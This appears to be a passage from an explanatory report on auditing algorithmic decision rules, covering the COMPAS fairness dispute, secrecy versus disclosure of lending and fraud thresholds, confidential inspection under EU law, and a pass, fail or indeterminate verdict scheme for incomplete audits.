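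Even outcome data may not settle a dispute if the parties haven't agreed on a standard. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the argument over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were more often wrongly labelled high-risk. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, so more access to the model would not have resolved the disagreement. An auditor should name the standard before seeing the results, for the same reason a developer should fix candidate thresholds before seeing outcomes.

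### The case for secrecy

Operators have legitimate reasons to withhold some of this material. A credit model may have cost millions to develop, and the records contain financial details about people who never agreed to let an auditor read them. Publishing a routing rule can also help people get around it.

How much disclosure helps applicants game the system depends on what the lender publishes. If applicants know that every loan above €50,000 goes to an officer, some will ask for €49,900. The approval threshold of 0.80 is much less useful by itself, because an applicant also needs to know how to raise the score. Some ways of raising it are also desirable, since someone who pays off a credit card to qualify for a loan may really have become a safer borrower.

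In payment fraud the risk is greater, but secrecy offers limited protection. Suppose a bank sends every payment above a secret amount between €0 and €1,000 to an analyst. A fraudster who can see whether a payment was held up can try €500, then €250 or €750, and keep halving the range. Ten test payments are enough to find the limit to within €1, while an honest customer who makes one payment learns almost nothing about it.

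Random checks are a better defence because they leave no amount completely safe. If the bank audits a random 10% of payments below the limit, a fraudster who makes 20 such payments has an 88% chance of facing at least one audit. The bank could then disclose more of its rule with less risk, and the audits would provide the outcome data it needs to set thresholds.

Where secrecy is justified, the operator can still show the material to someone bound by confidentiality. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court rejected a general rule that trade secrets override the right to an explanation. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The AI Act also gives market surveillance authorities access to documentation and data sets. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance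 and other checks have proved insufficient.

Confidential inspection requires the public to trust the inspector, and it can make findings hard to defend later. According to VDE's summary, draft ISO/IEC 24970 allows third parties to receive logs only if they can guarantee secure storage and deletion when they no longer need the data. An auditor who deletes the lender's files should at least keep their hashes and the detailed results, so that a second auditor can confirm which records the first one examined.

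Delayed disclosure suits rules that change often. The lender could publish version 13, with its old threshold of 0.70, once version 14 has replaced it. Anyone could compare the file with the hash published when version 13 took effect. The delay has to end before the deadline for complaints, or applicants will learn of a faulty rule too late to challenge it. Delay is less useful when a threshold stays the same for years, because disclosing the old rule also discloses the current one.

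A zero-knowledge proof can show that the lender applied the thresholds it committed to without revealing them. But people can't argue that a threshold is too high if they can't see it. A lender that relies on such proofs should also let a regulator inspect the thresholds and the reasons for choosing them.

### When the auditor cannot tell

With limited access, a reviewer will be unable to resolve some checks. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) gives such checks their own verdict, "indeterminate", alongside pass and fail. This verdict describes the result of an audit check and is separate from the "undetermined" output of the lender's model.

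Case developed the method for a narrower problem than routing. Suppose an organisation declares that a rule stays the same as long as its content doesn't change, but its software issues a new rule identifier whenever anyone edits the text. Every log entry may be accurate, yet the software uses a definition of "the same rule" that nobody declared. At the lender, correcting a spelling mistake could turn version 14 into version 15, and an auditor might then look for the effects of a policy change that never happened.

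To detect this, the auditor looks for a pair of records that are the same under the declared definition but that the software treats as different. The three possible verdicts are:

- **Pass:** the auditor had everything the check requires and found no such pair.
- **Fail:** the auditor had everything the check requires and can show such a pair.
- **Indeterminate:** something the check requires was missing or unverified, such as a reliable history of edits or the part of the software that controls the result.

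Case argues that an indeterminate verdict should carry no more weight than no examination. Privacy, security and trade secrets often prevent an auditor from finishing a check. If an audit report grouped these unfinished checks with the passes, a system that nobody could examine would appear to comply.

The same reasoning applies to an audit of routes. Suppose an auditor draws 299 of the lender's decisions at random and tries to recompute them. The route matches the rule in 289 cases, but the auditor can't check the other 10 because their inputs are unavailable. A report of "no violations found" would be true but misleading. If all 299 had matched, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of routes break the rule. Counting the 10 unchecked cases as violations raises that upper limit to about 5.6%.

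Counting those 10 cases as passes would also reward the lender for withholding its worst records. Counting them as failures would be unfair if, for example, the lender had destroyed an applicant's encryption key to comply with a valid erasure request. The auditor should report all three totals and the reason for each indeterminate result. A regulator can then treat a refusal to supply required records as a separate breach.

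Case also proves that new information can overturn a pass even if the software and the records stay the same. Suppose an auditor finds three rule files, A, B and C, which the software treats as different rules. Nothing in the declared history contradicts this, so the system passes. An edit history then shows that B is a reworded version of A, and C of B. All three are now the same rule under the organisation's own definition, but the software still separates them, so the system fails. If the history is accurate, extending it can't remove a failure that the auditor has already found.

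A passing audit result can also be invalid if the operator left out part of the software, or disclosed a field but not all of its uses. Case proves that a single counterexample refutes a claim of complete disclosure, but the audit itself can't establish that the claim is true. The lender's certificate should therefore state which applications, dates, policy versions and software components the auditor examined, and the auditor should repeat the check if any of these change.
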